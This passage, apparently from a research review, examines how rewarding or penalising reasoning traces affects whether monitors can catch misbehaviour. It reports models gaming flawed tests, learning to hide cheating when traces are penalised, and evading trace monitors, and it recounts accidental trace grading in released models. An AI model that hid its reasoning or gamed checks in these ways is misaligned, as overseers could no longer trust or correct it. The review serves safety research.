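More traces contained at least one consequential span, but a trace twice as long has twice as many chances to contain one. In the first three rows, consequential spans also made up a smaller share of the reasoning. Only the compressed model gained on both measures, perhaps because its traces already had little padding. For the anecdotes without a hint, the 95% interval for the change in the share of traces with a consequential span runs from −3 to +10 points, so there may have been no gain.

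The anecdote results come from a model trained for 50 steps. The team chose this cutoff afterwards, having found that the traces kept growing. By step 100, the average trace for a hinted anecdote had 135 sentences. The score is divided by the length of the output but not of the trace, so it does not discourage padding the trace.

### Rewarding an accurate monitor

If designers know what the monitor should look for, they can reward traces that lead it to the right verdict. The reward is +1 if the verdict is correct and −1 if it is wrong. MacDermott, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested rewards for monitor accuracy in *Reasoning Under Pressure*. According to *Monitorability Is Trainable*, the gains were limited and inconsistent, possibly because a right-or-wrong signal gives little guidance on how to change the trace.

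Anwar and colleagues got much stronger results with such a reward and compared it with the mutual-information score. They trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on three tasks, each with a flawed check. The coding task had two visible tests and one hidden test. The mathematics task accepted any negative number as correct. The third task, translating a theorem into Lean, a language for formal proofs, accepted any statement that compiled. Every run in the first three rows below also rewarded the model when a monitor judged its trace honest.

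| Reward added | Coding: cheats / really solves | Mathematics: cheats / really solves | Lean: cheats / really solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0% / 25.4% | 96.9% / 1.4% | 98.4% / 0.6% |
| Monitor accuracy | 5.5% / 79.3% | 0.7% / 25.6% | 6.3% / 31.9% |
| Mutual information | 11.9% / 71.2% | 1.3% / 19.0% | 25.8% / 23.3% |
| Only a correct check, with no monitor | 7.0% / 78.3% | 2.6% / 23.6% | 7.2% / 34.1% |

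The second row is easier to understand after adding up the rewards for the coding task.

| Behaviour | Passes visible tests | Looks honest | Monitor is right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real solution, honest trace | +1 | +1 | +1 | 3 |
| Failed attempt, honest trace | 0 | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Cheating, admitted | +1 | −1 | +1 | 1 |
| Cheating, concealed | +1 | +1 | −1 | 1 |

Under this combination, even an honest failure earns more reward than cheating. The labels used to judge whether the monitor was right also identify the cheating, so the combination in effect penalises it. A developer with such labels could use the correct check instead, which did about as well. Anwar and colleagues therefore treat the monitor-accuracy reward as an optimistic reference point rather than a practical method.

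The third row is more impressive because the mutual-information score is computed without these labels. In the mathematics task, a cheating model writes sensible working and then gives a negative number that doesn't follow from it. The cheating model's score was negative on average, because its output was less likely after its own trace than after the others. The model could raise its score by stating the trick in its trace, but then the monitor would penalise it, whereas solving the problem satisfies every reward.

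With the score, the model solved fewer mathematics and coding problems than with the correct check. The score's weight also needed tuning. When the weight was too high, a 3-billion-parameter model earned reward for degenerate outputs that were easy to predict and often contained no code.

The monitor's accuracy is weaker evidence that the mutual-information score works. With the score, the monitor was right about 89% of the time in coding, 94% in mathematics and 51% in Lean. A monitor that never flagged anything would have been right 88%, 99% and 74% of the time, because the models rarely cheated. The experiments are evidence that the score prevents cheating, but not that it makes the remaining cheating easier to catch.

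### How many influences did the monitor catch?

Monitor accuracy is harder to define when the question is whether a hint *influenced* the answer. Some answers that agree with the hint would have been the same without it, and you can't tell which from a single response. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out what an experimenter can still conclude.

Suppose a model gives the hinted answer 80 times out of 100 with the hint and 40 times out of 100 without it. Then the hint caused at least 40 of the 80 answers. A monitor reads the 80 traces and flags 48, or 60%. If the hint caused exactly 40 answers, the monitor may have flagged all 40 of them, or it may have flagged the 40 that would have occurred anyway and only 8 that the hint caused. So the monitor's causal recall, its detection rate on answers that the hint caused, could be anywhere from 20% to 100%.

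In general, let p₁ and p₀ be the rates of the hinted answer with and without the hint, T the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags, and R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁. Then

max(0, (T + R − 1)/R) ≤ causal recall ≤ min(1, T/R)

An existing measure, minimal-criterion sensitivity, equals the upper bound, so it would give this monitor a perfect score. The two bounds are equal when the model never gives the hinted answer without the hint. Experimenters can therefore get more precise results by choosing hints that point to answers the model would otherwise almost never give.

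### Three ways to teach disclosure

Fu and colleagues then trained models to describe such influences. They used pairs of prompts, one with an intervention and one without. The intervention may be extra evidence, a suggested answer, pressure to answer wrongly on purpose, or an incentive to deceive. They compared three methods.

- **Supervised fine-tuning:** A frozen copy of the model gets extra guidance to explain the role of the intervention and writes responses. After a screening step, the model trains on these responses without the guidance.
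- **Reinforcement learning:** One call to a judge model checks whether the answer follows the intervention. Another checks whether the trace cites the intervention as a reason and commits to that answer. The reward is +4 if both are true, −2 if only one is, and 0 if neither is.
- **On-policy self-distillation:** The model writes its own responses. A frozen copy with the extra guidance then predicts each token of the trace, and training moves the model's predictions towards a mixture of the copy's predictions with and without the guidance.

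The team used three monitors to test three models on 12 MonitorBench tasks. The score is a bound on causal recall multiplied by the share of other responses to the same prompts that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged. The scores below are out of 100 and use the lower bound, with GPT-OSS-120B as the monitor.

| Model | Before training | Supervised | Reinforcement | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
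| Qwen3.5-4B | 69.4 | 78.2 | 83.1 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.3 | 72.3 | 68.4 | 70.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2-24B | 36.6 | 50.6 | 61.6 | 45.8 |

The score rose in all 27 combinations of model, method and monitor with the upper bound, and in 26 with the lower bound. Some of the gains were tiny, especially for Qwen3.5-9B. The choice of bound can reverse the result on a single task. After self-distillation, Qwen3.5-4B gained 12.5 points on logic questions with a suggested answer under the upper bound but lost 6.2 under the lower bound.

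So rewards based on a monitor can work better than the results of MacDermott and colleagues suggested, at least when they specify what the trace should disclose. One worry is that the reinforcement learning version lets a model raise its reward by following harmful interventions more often. If the prompt encourages deception, for example, a model that deceives and explains why earns +4, while one that honestly refuses earns 0. A developer who uses this reward should therefore track how often the model follows harmful interventions as well as how often it discloses them. The other two methods partly avoid this problem because the guided copy also describes cases where it rejects the intervention.

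Fu and colleagues note that mutual information can reward a trace for content unrelated to the property the monitor is meant to detect. Their own methods avoid this by specifying the influence in advance, so they help less with misbehaviour that nobody has anticipated.

### Announcing the answer

The most serious problem with rewarding prediction is that a trace can predict the output just by stating it. Suppose rollout B still rambles about the history of primes but now ends with "The answer will be 77." The probability of 77 after B's trace rises from 0.40 to 0.95. A and B then both score 0.67, so the reward no longer distinguishes a trace that derives the answer from one that only states it.

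Comparing traces within a group only partly prevents a trace from earning reward by announcing its answer. If every rollout answers 77, announcing 77 earns nothing, because the other traces predict that answer just as well. When the answers differ, a trace can still earn reward just by announcing its own.

Anwar and colleagues looked for copied outputs in the reasoning traces from their three tasks. The complete program never appeared in the coding traces. The final answer appeared in 76% of the mathematics traces, but also in 84% of those from a model trained with the correct check. People and models normally state a result at the end of a calculation. In Lean, however, the complete output appeared in 53% of the traces, compared with none after training with the correct check. The copy typically began a little over halfway through the trace, and the model sometimes revised it, so it seems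 to have served as a draft.

When the researchers deleted the copied passages, the monitor's accuracy changed by at most 1.5 points. This is good evidence that the monitor didn't rely on those passages in the coding task, where the traces were still informative without them, but weak evidence for Lean, where the monitor was right only about half the time even with the copies.

They also tried to provoke the problem by training GPT-OSS-120B on GPQA with prompts that described the reward.

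| Reward and prompt | Traces that state the answer at least twice | Mutual-information score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only, ordinary prompt | 0.6% | 0.039 | 3.82 |
| Mutual information, ordinary prompt | 3.8% | 0.051 | 3.81 |
| Mutual information, told that predictable answers earn reward | 55.1% | 0.064 | 3.52 |
| Mutual information, told the formula and how to exploit it | 26.0% | 0.058 | 3.81 |

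A judge found a deliberate attempt to exploit the reward in only about 1% of traces, and Anwar and colleagues conclude that current models don't seem to game it. In the third row, however, where the model knew that predictable answers were rewarded, it repeated its answer in more than half of its traces and scored 26% higher than with the ordinary prompt. Its coverage was lower but still 3.52 out of 4, which means that the model kept most of its reasoning and added announcements of its answer.

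The evidence from *Monitorability Is Trainable* is inconclusive. Many of its sample traces end with "Final answer: yes" just before the output "yes", although the original model's traces often end similarly. A sentence that announces the answer can also count as consequential in Du and colleagues' test, so the larger share of traces with a consequential span could partly reflect more announcements.

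A related problem is that the model itself computes the probabilities, so a trace that only the model understands can earn the full reward. Anwar and colleagues saw signs of this when they rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for solving equations while convincing a monitor that it would fail. In one of five runs with the mutual-information score, the traces became unreadable and got by far the highest score, but the model could no longer solve the equations. Having the monitor compute the probabilities would remove the reward for traces the monitor can't read, though Anwar and colleagues didn't test this.

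A reasoning trace that announces an action is a useful warning if the monitor has to stop that action before the model takes it. If the monitor can read the output anyway, the announcement adds nothing, and the trace is useful only for what it reveals about how the model produced that output.

A designer who wants that explanation could delete the answer from every trace before computing the score, as Yu and colleagues do for SR. B's score would fall back to about 0.14, while A's would stay high because its list and running totals still point to 77. For programs and proofs, the designer would have to delete any long passage that the trace shares with the output, which could also remove legitimate drafts. A model might still give the answer in another form, such as "seven times eleven", so someone should also read a sample of the traces.

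## When to keep rewards off the reasoning

A model rewarded for announcing its answer in its reasoning trace pads the trace but hides nothing. A reward that favours leaving something out is worse, so many safety researchers argue that developers who read traces to catch misconduct shouldn't reward the traces at all.

### What a penalty teaches

Suppose a model sometimes games its unit tests and says so in its trace. If a grader, a model that scores responses during training, penalises any trace that mentions the gaming, the model can stop mentioning it but continue doing it. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) summarises this finding from 2025 work by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues.

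Penalizing reasoning that mentions cheating can teach a model to hide its cheating rather than stop. Suppose passing the tests earns a reward of 1, and the grader subtracts 1 from any trace that mentions gaming them. Open cheating then earns 0, while silent cheating earns 1, the same as a real solution. If the model can solve only a fifth of the problems, honest attempts earn 0.2 on average, so the reward favors silent cheating. Without the penalty, the model cheats just as much, but open and silent cheating both earn 1, so it has no incentive to hide the cheating.

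Traces can also reveal behavior that nobody thought to test for. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of how often six models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated. Depending on the model, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes examined from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If a grader had penalized these remarks as irrelevant, the models might have stopped writing them while still suspecting an evaluation.

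In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique*, OpenAI concluded from the 2025 work that directly optimising traces to meet specific criteria may improve performance for a while, but doesn't eliminate all misbehaviour and can lead a model to hide its intent. OpenAI recommended against "applying strong optimization pressure directly to the CoTs of frontier reasoning models". It presented this advice as provisional because it hoped later research would find a way to optimise traces without this drawback.

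### A reward on the output also reaches the trace

Hiding the trace from the grader doesn't fully solve the problem. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* notes that reinforcement learning on outputs can carry over to the trace. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a 2025 paper by Drori, Marks and colleagues, describes this effect. It can happen in two ways, both of which follow from how the update works.

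One is credit assignment. Let P(o) be a penalty that depends only on the output. The update is then

∇J = E[ (R(x, o) − P(o)) · (∇ log π(z | x) + ∇ log π(o | x, z)) ]

and P(o) multiplies the trace's term as well as the output's. Suppose a model answers correctly by using a leaked key, and a grader subtracts 1 if the output mentions the key. After a trace that mentions the key, 60% of outputs mention it too. After a trace that doesn't, 10% do. If the two kinds of trace are equally common, the average penalty is 0.35. The candid trace does 0.25 worse than average and the silent one 0.25 better, so training makes candid traces rarer even though the grader never read one.

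A penalty on outputs may also affect the reasoning trace through shared parameters. The same network writes both, so an update that teaches it to avoid a subject in its outputs could make it avoid that subject in its traces, even if the penalty is applied only to the output's tokens.

Each route suggests a change to training. To block the credit, a developer can apply the task reward to the whole rollout but the penalty only to the output's tokens:

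E[ R(x, o) · ∇ log π(z, o | x) − P(o) · ∇ log π(o | x, z) ]

In the example, the candid and silent traces then get the same training signal because their answers are equally correct. However, the model gets no credit for planning an acceptable output in its trace, which may make the penalty less effective.

To stop the carry-over, a developer can use separate weights for the trace and the output, so that training the output doesn't directly change the trace. This needs more memory, and the output may differ from the trace more often, for example by leaving out the key when the trace mentions it. These drawbacks are worth accepting for monitoring, because the trace then reveals more than the answer does.

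Using separate weights for the reasoning trace and the output does not stop a penalty on the output from being credited to the trace, and blocking that credit leaves the weights shared. DeepSeek's helpfulness reward for R1 scored only the final summary, so the grader did not read the trace. Unless training also blocked the credit, that reward still influenced the trace.

### What the laboratories have committed to

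The best-known joint statement, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Mikulik and colleagues, 2025), is fairly mild. It describes monitoring as imperfect but promising, and possibly fragile. It recommends that frontier developers consider how their development decisions affect monitoring, but doesn't ask them to rule out rewards on traces. Its 41 authors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

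OpenAI's own policy is stricter. In March 2026, its paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* repeated a commitment not to directly optimise the traces of its frontier reasoning models. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, rewards that make traces shorter, more readable or more consistent in style are also a concern, because they might stop the traces from reflecting the model's actual reasoning. Taken literally, the policy rules out Kimi's length reward, DeepSeek's language reward and most of the other rewards on traces described so far.

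Whether to keep rewards off the reasoning depends heavily on what a developer wants from the trace. A length reward can be worthwhile because it saves tokens, but it is riskier for a company that relies on traces to supervise agents.

### Grading by accident

A rule like this only helps if the training code follows it. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that graders had seen the traces in some training runs for released models. A new automated system had found the problem. The errors affected GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and the mini versions of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, but not GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first model for which OpenAI had promised to publish figures on how well the model can control its trace.

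SDP Noticias' *OpenAI detecta error en GPT-5 y descarta riesgos de seguridad inmediatos* gives a breakdown by type of reward. A prompt injection is text that someone plants in a web page or document to try to give the model new instructions.

| What the grader scored | Models | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the whole trajectory | GPT-5.4 Thinking | under 0.6% |
| Usefulness of the whole trajectory | GPT-5.4 mini | under 1.5% |
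| Unnecessary requests for confirmation (penalised) | GPT-5.1 to 5.4 Instant, GPT-5.3 mini | not given |
| Prompt injections that succeeded (penalised) | GPT-5.2 to 5.4 Instant, GPT-5.3 mini | under 0.3% |

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that saw an early draft of the disclosure, puts the share of GPT-5.4 Thinking trajectories at 1.5%, not 0.6%. The two figures may measure different things or come from different versions of the disclosure. Both shares are small, and none of these graders checked for admissions of misconduct.

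OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability. According to Redwood Research, the main evidence is that giving the grader access to the trace had no easily measured effect on the rewards, and that the monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, but not that of GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found the score unaffected.

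Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI's conclusion, and its reviewer writes that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about rare statements. Suppose the model mentions a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader penalizes only those. Since 1.5% of all trajectories were affected, that would be 15 in every million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) The model could learn to omit the goal without changing anything else in its traces, and the monitorability score would stay the same. The reviewer thinks there is perhaps a 3% chance that something like this happened.

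The comparison of graders isn't sensitive enough to rule this out. OpenAI compared a grader that saw the traces with one that didn't, and they agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked the traces but had slightly different prompts. If those two disagree 3% of the time, seeing the trace could change 1% of the scores without anyone noticing. Redwood Research guesses that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens, in which case as many as

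1% × 1.5% × 10¹³ = 1.5 billion

tokens could have come from trajectories whose scores the trace had changed. That may be more reinforcement learning than most published experiments on damaged traces have used at all.

OpenAI partly answered this with experiments that deliberately put pressure on traces. In all but one, the pressure affected more samples than in any of the released models, and it still didn't change the properties OpenAI measured. Redwood Research finds this convincing for properties such as how confident a trace sounds. But rare mentions of a bad goal might respond to training at a different speed, so Redwood would like to see the experiments repeated with a property closer to that.

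Developers might still be able to monitor a model damaged in this way in practice. If it set out to do something harmful, its trace would probably still describe the plan, because carrying out a complicated action takes reasoning. But developers would lose early evidence that the model had harmful goals.

Anthropic has made similar mistakes on a larger scale. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's reasoning traces to the reward function, as Anthropic disclosed in its risk update for that model. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6 episodes, mostly near the end of training, and Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its process then. The reward may not have depended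 on the exposed traces, so 8% is an upper limit on the share of Mythos's training that could have directly penalised their content.

These incidents have an easy technical fix. OpenAI's detection system uses simple pattern matching to search the reward's inputs for text from the trace. Any developer with a similar policy could run such a check before training, which takes much less work than investigating a released model.

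### Whether models can control their traces

Rewarding a model's reasoning trace is more dangerous if the model is good at changing what it writes there. CoT controllability is how well a model can alter its trace when instructed to. OpenAI built CoT-Control to measure this. Each of its over 13,000 tasks combines a benchmark question with an instruction about the trace, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a certain word.

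The results looked reassuring in March 2026, when compliance across 13 reasoning models ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often noted in the trace that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised compliance only slightly. Larger models complied somewhat more, but longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning lowered compliance. Controllability fell by more than a factor of ten in one run that trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on mathematics.

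OpenAI inferred that models might also struggle to hide their reasoning from a monitor, but it called the test a proxy and said it didn't know why the scores were so low. The Decoder points out that the study didn't try to raise controllability by fine-tuning or targeted reinforcement learning.

Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, found part of the explanation in how traces begin. The probability that a trace opens with "Okay" is 99.89% for Qwen3-32B and 99.52% for OLMo-3.1-32B-Think. An instruction to reason in capital letters or in Spanish barely changes these probabilities. The usual opening already breaks the instruction, and the model tends to continue in the same style.

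They then banned the usual opening words "Okay" and "Alright" and let each model choose another. The table gives average compliance over eight kinds of instruction, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Condition | Qwen3-32B | OLMo-3.1-32B-Think |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 0.078 | 0.029 |
| Usual openings banned | 0.254 | 0.225 |
| Usual openings banned, with an example in the prompt | 0.490 | 0.374 |

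Much of the apparent inability was therefore a fixed habit in the first word or two. When every rollout in a GRPO group begins with the same word, the group's advantages add up to zero, so they give that word no net push (leaving aside any adjustment for length). Training on answers therefore does little to weaken a universal opening. In the OLMo mathematics run, the score may have fallen because the habit grew stronger while the model's control over the rest of its trace stayed the same. Measuring compliance at several checkpoints, with the usual opening banned, would settle this.

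Other groups have also raised the scores. According to Van Deventer and colleagues, Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh did it in April 2026 with a small amount of fine-tuning, and Jose did it in September with stronger prompts and demonstrations. GLM-5.2, one of the models Van Deventer and colleagues tested, followed half of the instructions without any help. Their scoring and tasks differ from OpenAI's, so this result isn't directly comparable with 15.4%, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning models in general can't follow such instructions.

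Following instructions to add something to the reasoning or change its style, such as numbering sentences or writing in capitals, seems to require a different ability from following instructions to leave something out. Across 12 models, those better at adding and restyling tended to be slightly worse at omitting, with an average correlation of −0.29. On physics questions where a monitor had to identify which theorems the model used, monitorability correlated positively with scores for adding and restyling (0.29 to 0.74) but negatively with scores for omitting a word and avoiding the first person (−0.55 and −0.37).

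That pattern makes sense, because hiding something from a monitor is closer to leaving out a word than to writing in capitals. But it rests on only 12 models, many of which scored near the maximum for monitorability on this test, and it didn't hold on all the other tests. On one set of moral judgments, for example, all the correlations were positive. Avoiding a word is also different from concealing the idea behind it. At most, the results show that a single average for controllability mixes abilities that a safety team would want to see separately.

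There is some evidence that controllability predicts real concealment. Van Deventer and colleagues describe 2026 work by Haskins, Chughtai and Engels, who trained models on documents about monitoring and found that controllability predicted how much the models then obscured their reasoning. The link held for some instructions, such as starting each sentence with a given phrase, but not for instructions to change letter case.

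### Rewards, data and architecture

OpenAI's findings became less reassuring in November 2026, when Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability. Better pretraining and some architecture changes also improved how well models reason without a trace. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they scale.

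They measured pretraining by perplexity, the exponential of a model's average loss per token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Models with lower perplexity are better predictors, and they could do more reasoning without writing it out.

As base models improve, they can answer more problems without their reasoning traces, as they can with "What is 6 × 8?", so an outcome reward has less influence on the reasoning. A policy of never grading traces can't prevent this, because rewards on traces don't cause it.

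| Change | What it can increase | Would keeping graders off the trace prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower perplexity after pretraining | Reasoning without a trace | No |
| Some changes in architecture | Reasoning without a trace | No |
| Reinforcement learning | Controllability | Only the part due to grading traces |
| Model-generated training data | Controllability | No, but developers could screen the data |

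The third row seems to contradict the OLMo run, where controllability fell by a factor of ten. The OLMo model trained only on mathematics, while commercial models train on many kinds of task, including some that reward following detailed instructions. If skill at following instructions carries over to the reasoning trace, reinforcement learning could raise controllability in commercial models even though it lowered it in OLMo. Training the same base model on each kind of task and measuring controllability throughout would test this plausible guess.

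The fourth row matches an earlier concern from Redwood Research, which notes that OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes models on outputs from previous ones, so a model could inherit habits from a predecessor whose reasoning traces had been damaged. Redwood thinks this inheritance, together with the effect of output rewards on reasoning, is plausibly a bigger problem than the small amount of accidental trace grading. It therefore warns against focusing too much on preventing direct training on traces.

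A developer can separate the effect of rewards from that of architecture by having the model answer immediately, without a reasoning trace, at several points in training. If it does well before reinforcement learning starts, the trace was already unnecessary, and the cause is pretraining or architecture. If its immediate answers improve only during reinforcement learning, it learned to do without the trace during that training. If they stay poor while the traces become less informative, the model still needs its trace but has stopped writing some of its reasoning there, and the rewards and training data are the first things to check.

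Cost, like architecture, pushes developers toward models that are harder to monitor. According to Inc. Russia's account of the November study, a smaller model with a long trace can sometimes match a larger model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power to answer, which adds up over millions of requests. Marcus (2026), in *Red Alert*, relays a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI was working on a technique that makes models reveal less of their thinking. That account is second-hand and doesn't describe how the technique works, so it's unclear whether a reward or the architecture would cause the change.

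The effect of all this on monitoring in practice is less clear. According to Inc. Russia, the study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, and in separate tests the more controllable models were no better at evading monitors. But OpenAI's documentation describes a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as better than GPT-6 Astra at evading trace monitoring in some tests. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this documentation in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

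A full trace can even make a monitor worse, possibly because it can contain convincing excuses for violations as well as evidence of them. The UK's AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra look for violations by GPT-6 Astra in a simulated security task. Exame reports that the monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the complete reasoning. Nobody has published the number of cases or explained the result. The institute suggests that models from the same family may share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked it to use only OpenAI's models to process full traces. By contrast, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that reading the trace could be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone.

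### The case for never rewarding traces

Even if only some rewards on traces cause concealment, opponents of such rewards can argue that a developer has no good way to find out which ones do. The most important statements may appear in one trace in a thousand, and training could remove them without changing any benchmark. Leaving the trace unrewarded at least preserves the main reason for trusting it, which is that training shaped it to be useful for the answer, not to look a certain way. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* attributes this reason to Korbak and colleagues and to Shah and Dragan.

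A complete ban is also easier to enforce, because a program can check whether a grader receives the trace but not whether a particular reward is harmless. A company that allows some rewards on traces has to argue about every new one, probably under commercial pressure to save tokens.

The weakness of this approach is that training still shapes an unrewarded trace. Rewards on outputs affect it, as do the pretraining text and the fine-tuning examples. Yu and colleagues saw traces shrink to a sentence with no reward on them. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* studied grade-school mathematics with no monitor and no pressure on the trace, and still found that a trace can be necessary for the answer while containing the wrong derivation. Someone reading that trace would misunderstand how the model solved the problem.

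### Rewards that don't depend on a monitor

A second group would allow rewards on traces as long as the score doesn't come from a monitor looking for misconduct. If the reward checks each arithmetic step, for example, the score is the same whether or not the trace also admits to using a leaked key. The admission may even raise a mutual-information reward if it makes the output easier to predict. *Monitorability Is Trainable* gives the best argument for intervening. It treats monitoring as transfer learning, in which a model learns to produce outputs that earn reward and an observer hopes to use the resulting trace to predict behaviour. Ordinary training doesn't reward the model for preserving details that only the observer needs, so they can be lost even without intervention.

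A developer can test whether a reward is neutral towards honesty by taking a trace that admits to a shortcut, deleting the admission, and computing the reward again. If the reward rises, it favours omitting the admission, whatever its designer intended.

Length penalties fail this test. Suppose L1-Exact has a target of 800 tokens and two rollouts give the same right answer. One trace has 800 tokens, and the other is the same plus a 20-token sentence that admits to using the key. Their rewards are 1 and 0.994, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so in a group of two the advantages become +1 and −1. The admission is penalized as heavily as a wrong answer would be. In practice, trace lengths vary for many other reasons, so the effect would be much noisier, but it could still add up over a long run on prompts that the model always gets right.

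The same calculation applies to accidental grading. Redwood Research assumes that a grader's influence on the trace is proportional to its share of the variation in reward. If training normalises rewards within each group, even a tiny effect of the trace on reward can dominate in groups where the other rewards are tied.

### Teaching disclosure

The remaining option is to train the model to mention what influenced it. In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu and colleagues argue that better monitors aren't enough, because a monitor can't find information that the trace doesn't contain. Ordinary training on right answers may add some of the missing information, but only as a side effect that depends heavily on the data.

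A developer can teach disclosure without rewarding it, by fine-tuning the model on traces that mention such influences and then running reinforcement learning with no grader on the trace. Yu and colleagues similarly used a few dozen expert traces to establish useful reasoning before they rewarded answers. The verbalization fine-tuning that Turpin and colleagues proposed in 2025 takes this approach. It complies with a ban on grading traces during reinforcement learning, so the two positions are closer than they seem.

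Fine-tuning a model to disclose shortcuts helps only if the habit survives reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on answers gives equal reward to a trace that mentions a shortcut and one that doesn't, so it doesn't directly discourage disclosure. A reward on the output can remove the habit through the two routes described earlier, and so can a length penalty. A developer should therefore measure disclosure both after fine-tuning and at the end of reinforcement learning, using a shortcut that reinforcement learning rewards.

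Critics can also object that this trains the skill they are worried about, since a model that has learned to write what a developer wants in its trace may have become more controllable in general. Small amounts of fine-tuning do raise controllability. Van Deventer and colleagues found that the ability to add things to a trace mostly correlated with better monitorability, which somewhat eases this concern. A careful developer would measure the model's ability to leave things out of its trace before and after the training, and stop if it rises.

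Mentioning a hint is also different from accurately describing its influence. Zaman and Srivastava found, according to Exame, that a hint can shape the steps of a trace without being named in it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed for not mentioning the hint counted as faithful by other measures. Training on mentions alone could therefore add a stock sentence to traces whose steps already showed the hint's influence.

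The choice also depends on which mistake is easier to undo. If a developer leaves the trace alone and later finds it unreadable, they can still add a reward or have another model rewrite the trace for users. Rewarding the trace is harder to undo, because a developer who later suspects that it hides something has to go back to an earlier checkpoint and may not know which one is unaffected. For a frontier model that acts on its own and whose traces a safety team reads, that is a good reason to keep graders off the trace, block credit from output penalties from reaching it where possible, and teach disclosure before reinforcement learning begins. A reward for clear and correct steps is easier to justify for a small model that explains homework to students, because the risk is much lower.

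## Combining rewards and checking the trained model

A developer who rewards the reasoning trace still has to combine that reward with the one for correct answers. Adding the two can stop one from improving further, as happened with REMuL's matching reward when it was combined with a bonus for correctness.

### Four ways to combine two rewards

In this table, r is the outcome reward (1 or 0), a is a score for the trace between 0 and 1, and w is its weight.

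| Method | What training maximises | What it protects | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | r + w·a | A signal about the trace even when every answer is wrong | A good trace can make up for a wrong answer if w is large |
| Bonus for right answers only | r + w·r·a | The lead of right answers over wrong ones | Prompts the model never solves give no signal |
| Constraint | r, while the average of a stays above a target | A target the designer can state in plain units | The average can hide terrible individual traces |
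| Separate updates | r on some tokens, a on others | Each set of tokens from the other reward | Both rewards may need to act on the same tokens |

Changing a reward's weight in a weighted sum often has less effect than a designer expects. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on competition mathematics with one reward for a right answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. With ordinary GRPO, cutting the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of AIME responses over the limit by less than half a point, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. Staying under the limit is much easier than solving the problem, and a smaller model in the same study learned to keep its responses short enough within about 100 steps while its correctness fell.

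Giving the length reward only for right answers removes the incentive to be brief and wrong. With GRPO, this raised AIME accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3%, but the share of responses over the limit also rose, from 2.1% to 29.2%. The bonus also doesn't depend on how the model got the right answer. A designer can reverse the condition and reward the answer only if the reasoning passes a check, as the strictest form of Gui's *FaithRL* does for each step, but the result then depends on how good the checker is.

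### A multiplier that adjusts itself

With a constraint, the designer chooses a target and lets the training program find the weight. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, set a budget of B tokens for the average response. A response of L tokens has a cost of

c = max(L/B − 1, 0)

and earns r − λc. After each batch, the program updates the multiplier λ using the batch's average length L̄:

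λ ← λ + η(L̄/B − 1)

Here η sets how fast λ adjusts, and λ must stay between zero and a ceiling. λ rises when the average response is over the length budget and falls to zero when responses stay within it. Once λ is zero, training rewards only the answers.

Without the max in these formulas, a response already within the budget would earn more by getting even shorter, and in the team's tests this pushed the model towards extremely short outputs. Without the ceiling, λ could grow until wrong answers scored higher than right ones. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, for example, a right answer of 4,000 tokens has a cost of 1. If λ reached 1.5, that answer would earn −0.5, less than the 0 for a short wrong answer. The team therefore sets the ceiling at B/(L_max − B), where L_max is the longest response allowed. If L_max is 4,000 tokens, the ceiling is 1, so the long right answer never earns less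 than 0.

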